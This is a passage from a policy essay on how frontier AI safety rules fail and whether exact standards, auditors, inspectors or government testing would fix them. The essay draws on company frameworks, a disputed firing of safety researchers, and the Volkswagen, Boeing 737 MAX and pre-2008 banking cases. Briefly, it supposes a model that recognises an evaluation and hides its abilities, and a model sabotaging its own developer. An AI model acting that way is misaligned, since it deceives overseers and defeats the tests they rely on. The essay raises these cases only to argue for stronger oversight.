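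The argument is weaker when A has a clear lead, because B's model is then a poor substitute. It also doesn't justify weaker protection against A's model sabotaging A's own work. Anthropic's new policy partly reflects this, since the company will adopt stronger safeguards if other developers do or if it has a clear lead.

The old promise had exceptions. The first policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also allowed this when any rival was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic has therefore moved from strict safeguards that it could lower to weaker ones that it may raise.

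Williams and Freund also report that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. A more exact threshold would weaken that incentive, and an outside assessor could remove it. They came to view the update more favourably, because they prefer honesty about constraints to promises a company won't keep. But they argue that if collective action is the main problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. They also note that the new policy requires outside review of a risk report only when a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has heavily redacted the report.

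OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has a similar clause. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

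These conditions are fairly specific, but they tie OpenAI's safeguards to those of its least careful rival. If the rival's safeguards stopped 30 per cent of attackers, OpenAI could in principle lower its own figure from 95 per cent to 31 and still be "more protective". The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet as the rival's safeguards get worse, because attackers can already use the rival's model instead. OpenAI also decides whether its own change meets the conditions.

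Employees could check such decisions, because they see evidence that outsiders do not. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR, the outside evaluator, was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was the manner of communication. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns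 or speaking out".

The public record does not show which account is right. Either way, OpenAI set the rules for contact with an outside evaluator, investigated the alleged breach and chose the penalty. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate. That list does not include private evaluators such as METR, so a company can still largely control what evaluators learn from its staff.

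### Why exact standards may need an institution

Another view is that exact standards come from bodies with expert staff, legal authority and access to models, so building those bodies should not wait for the standards. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) takes this approach, calling on governments to set safety and robustness standards while investing in the science, expertise and secure infrastructure needed to test models. Governments may also hold sensitive data that private testers lack.

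A Senate bill from September 2025 would have the Department of Energy test AI systems before permanent rules are written. The testing programme would include attacks by expert testers and third-party evaluations, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight tied to the test results, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department could therefore start testing without a finished threshold, and the results would help Congress write one.

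Some of the best existing measurements support this view. The British government's AI Security Institute built the simulated network for cyber tests. METR could estimate how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated because METR staff spent eleven weeks inside the company. Neither organisation could have measured as much from public documents.

The biology trials are a partial exception. Active Site ran the largest one without regulatory authority, and the main difficulties were how long it took and how few novices succeeded. A regulator could have paid for more participants and perhaps obtained newer models, but the cells would have taken just as long to grow.

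A body that relies on companies for its expertise may also write rules that suit them. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has warned that the largest companies' agendas could shape federal AI policy, according to Biometric Update. A regulator would then have the authority to set exact standards but might set them too low.

### Putting defences or companies at the centre

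The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that policy should mainly make society more resilient, and that the best place to stop misuse is often outside the model. An email filter can catch a fraudulent message whichever model wrote it. A capability threshold, by contrast, stops helping once attackers can get the same ability from a model the rule does not cover.

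OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a temporary "defender's window", in which people who protect computer systems could use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers have equally capable models. Microsoft wants governments and industry to make similar use of the period between a frontier breakthrough and its wider spread. For biology, Microsoft recommends stronger screening of customers and the genetic sequences they order. Both companies also support testing frontier models, so they treat defences as an addition to thresholds.

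Defences are also hard to specify. A company that makes DNA needs to know which sequences to refuse and how closely a modified sequence must resemble a pathogen's to count as dangerous. Defences also take time to spread. A developer can restrict its model in a day, while a small hospital may take months to install a security patch. Defences also do little about a model that sabotages the company developing it.

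Two other critics, Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, argued in 2025 that the law should identify the companies most likely to create serious risks and oversee each company as a whole. Ball's draft statute defines spending on AI research and development using standard American accounting rules, and treats two businesses as affiliated if one owns at least 25 per cent of the other's voting interests. Rules based on spending could cover a company that trains several medium-sized models, or one that uses its best model only internally.

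This approach replaces some difficult questions with ones accountants already know how to handle. But the draft counts only spending "predominantly attributable" to frontier AI research, so someone still has to decide what counts as frontier. An inspector who knows which company to supervise also needs to know what the company must do before it releases a dangerous model. For that, even rules for whole companies need a capability test, or at least a description of the danger.

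### What auditors could settle

Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors use confidential information to check an AI company's claims, with four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors mainly assess a particular system and rely heavily on information from the company. The second level requires more access to confidential information and a broader examination of the company. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

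Such levels would make audit requirements more exact. A law that demands only "an independent audit" could let the company decide what the auditor sees, but requiring a second-level audit would settle much of this in advance. An auditor could also establish facts about safeguards more exactly, such as how many people can copy a model's weights.

Auditors need supervision too, especially when the company they examine pays them. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more in 2000 from consulting for the company than from auditing it. After the Enron scandal, the United States created a board to supervise the auditors of public companies, and Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on it. They also want each audit finding to state the conditions under which it holds, so that it lapses when the company changes the model substantially.

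The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require very large developers to hire licensed verifiers with access to unredacted material. The verifiers would judge whether a developer's framework and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels" of protection against catastrophe, according to the *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. The phrase doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, but verifiers who applied it to several companies could develop a shared interpretation. The bill would also fine developers up to $1 million per violation per day.

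California has begun to create similar bodies. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, a new law, SB 813, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to designate organisations to assess frontier models, and another, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors a year later. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, models will complete tasks about 12 times as long by the first date and more than 100 times as long by the second.

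### What inspectors and government tests could settle

An audit can miss decisions that a company makes between visits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to employees'. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Government supervisors sometimes work inside banks, which is a precedent for this arrangement. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei reports that a White House accord advocates similar steps for other companies.

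Evaluators inside a company could record exactly when a model finished training, when staff began using it for research and whether its safeguards were working at the time. These records would make a waiting period much easier to enforce. But evaluators who depend on a company's invitation may not be able to publish what they find, as the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic showed.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would place federal examiners inside the companies, with full access to facilities and models. With its common hazard scale, an examiner could check whether a model at a given hazard level had the required safeguards, without first deciding what "significantly help" means. The agencies would test the scale against real incidents, which is practical in cybersecurity but much harder in biology, where there are hardly any.

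Mandatory government testing could replace each company's own choices with one procedure. Every developer would have the same token budget, the same number of attempts and the same rule for whether uncertain results count for or against it. Microsoft wants such tests before the release of models that define the frontier. It also wants legislation that authorizes governments in advance to impose further measures, from extra monitoring to restrictions on computing power.

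A mandatory test is of limited use if the tester cannot act on the result. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposal to require an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, before each frontier release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could proceed if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the rule would constrain developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed.

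Even if a law stated its testing requirement exactly, the number of staff available to run the tests would determine which models actually had to meet it. Suppose five developers each release six frontier models a year, and a team needs four weeks to test one. Two teams could test 26 of the 30 models if the releases were evenly spaced, and the other four would reach the public without a completed evaluation. Two releases in the same week could cause further delays.

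The institute also suggests that, because there are only about five leading developers, a government team might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. That is a good argument if the government can recruit the necessary experts, but Brundage and colleagues prefer not to rely entirely on governments for expertise and speed.

The White House finalised a framework for testing AI models in August 2026, with voluntary participation by companies, but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not check whether the agreed tests were demanding. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), Senate negotiators have discussed a stronger system that would include a power to block unsafe models and a legal duty of care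 for AI companies. Their draft would also override state AI laws.

### Volkswagen, Boeing and the banks

Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows how a company can evade an exact limit. The American standard for its diesel cars allowed 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. Volkswagen installed software that recognised the laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure cars' emissions on ordinary roads, and found that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after American regulators threatened not to approve its new diesels.

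The law was well worded. Besides setting a numerical limit, it banned "defeat devices" in general, so the software was illegal even though the cars passed the test. The test was the weak point, because the company knew what it would involve. Enforcement also mattered a lot. Most of the roughly 11 million affected cars were in Europe, which also had exact limits. The European Commission's own researchers had reported high emissions on the road in 2011, but the national authorities that approved the cars did little about it.

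A frontier model could behave like one of these cars if it recognised an evaluation and hid its ability. Volkswagen's engineers designed their software to cheat, but a model might learn to do so without its developer intending it. A ban on deliberate cheating would therefore be too narrow, and testers would need unannounced tests that resemble ordinary use.

The aviation regulator relied too much on Boeing when it certified the 737 MAX. A new automatic system could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and it contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The aviation limit of one failure in a billion flight-hours applies only to failures classed as catastrophic. Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of the system in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would respond within seconds. The limit for a major failure is one in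 100,000 flight-hours, 10,000 times less strict.

The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. About 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 of them, and key officials did not fully understand how powerful the system had become during development. Delegation was not enough by itself to cause the failure, since it had existed for decades while flying became much safer. But the FAA had too few people and too little information to challenge Boeing's assumption. AI developers make a similar classification when they decide whether their own model is High or Critical, usually with less supervision than Boeing had.

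Aviation and car regulators had settled on exact limits long before the failures, so although these cases seem to favour stronger institutions, they cannot show what happens when an institution has power but no good measure of risk. Banking before the 2008 financial crisis is a better example. Government supervisors already worked inside the largest American banks, but their rules treated mortgage securities with the highest credit ratings as very safe. A bank needed only about $1.60 of capital for every $100 it held of them. The ratings were badly wrong, so a supervisor could have enforced the rule perfectly and still left the bank with too little capital.

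### Sorting AI's failures by cause

The documented failures of AI rules have different causes, and many have more than one. For each failure, the table shows whether clearer wording, a better test or an outside body with legal power would probably have prevented or settled it.

| Failure | Clearer text | Better test | Outside body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's old novel-weapons threshold covered ordinary models | Yes | No | Partly, by following the rule's purpose |
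| OpenAI and its critics read the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex differently | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| SB 53 did not cover DeepSeek's models | Yes | No | Only with the power to add models |
| Biology tests could not rule danger in or out | No | Yes | No, though it could decide who bears the doubt |
| Anthropic's research had sped up 1.97 times by one indicator, against a threshold of 2 | Partly | Partly | Yes, by ruling on close cases |
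| Anthropic and OpenAI made different release decisions in April 2026 after similar cyber results | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Anthropic narrowed a security standard eight days before a launch | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic withdrew its promise to act alone | No | Partly | Yes |
| OpenAI left a disputed safeguard out of its legal framework | Yes, in the statute | No | Yes |
| Anthropic removed important evidence from METR's public report | No | No | Yes |

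An outside body would probably have prevented or settled seven of the ten cases, clearer text four, and a better test one. This count favours institutions too strongly, because a body with enough power can settle almost any dispute, even if it settles it badly. The count also favours failures that the public hears about, such as withdrawn promises, while a test that misses a dangerous ability may go unnoticed until someone uses that ability. The biology failure could matter more than several of the others combined, and legal power would not have solved it.

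Rewriting a flawed rule is usually the quickest way to fix it. Anthropic revised the novel-weapons threshold within months of acknowledging that it was flawed. A legislature would take longer, but a regulator with the power to amend definitions could move almost as fast. New institutions need laws, money and experts who might earn much more at the companies they inspect. On present evidence, building those institutions is harder than writing usable rules for incident reporting, access to models, security and many cyber tests. Measuring novice uplift in biology and the speed of AI research is at least as hard as building the institutions, and inspectors would often have to act without a clear answer.

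### What evidence would change this assessment

One way to test a rule is to give two qualified teams the same threshold and the same evidence about 20 past models, and have them decide separately which models crossed it. If they agreed on 18, the rule would be clear enough for a regulator to apply, although both teams could still share a mistaken assumption. If they agreed on 11, they would be doing little better than chance, since two people tossing coins would agree on about 10. Giving either team legal power would not then make its decisions reliable.

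The European Commission already has such power, and its first enforcement cases will provide evidence about which task is harder. If courts reject its decisions because nobody can say what the Code of Practice requires, the case for better specification will become stronger. If the Commission can identify violations but has too few experts to pursue them, a lack of institutional capacity will remain the main obstacle.

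Illinois will begin requiring audits in 2028. If auditors with full access approved every company, and other experts then found serious dangers missing from the companies' frameworks, the auditors would have done their job, but the legislature would need to require more of the frameworks. Voluntary promises would deserve more trust if several companies kept expensive safeguards while a close rival sold an equally capable model without them.
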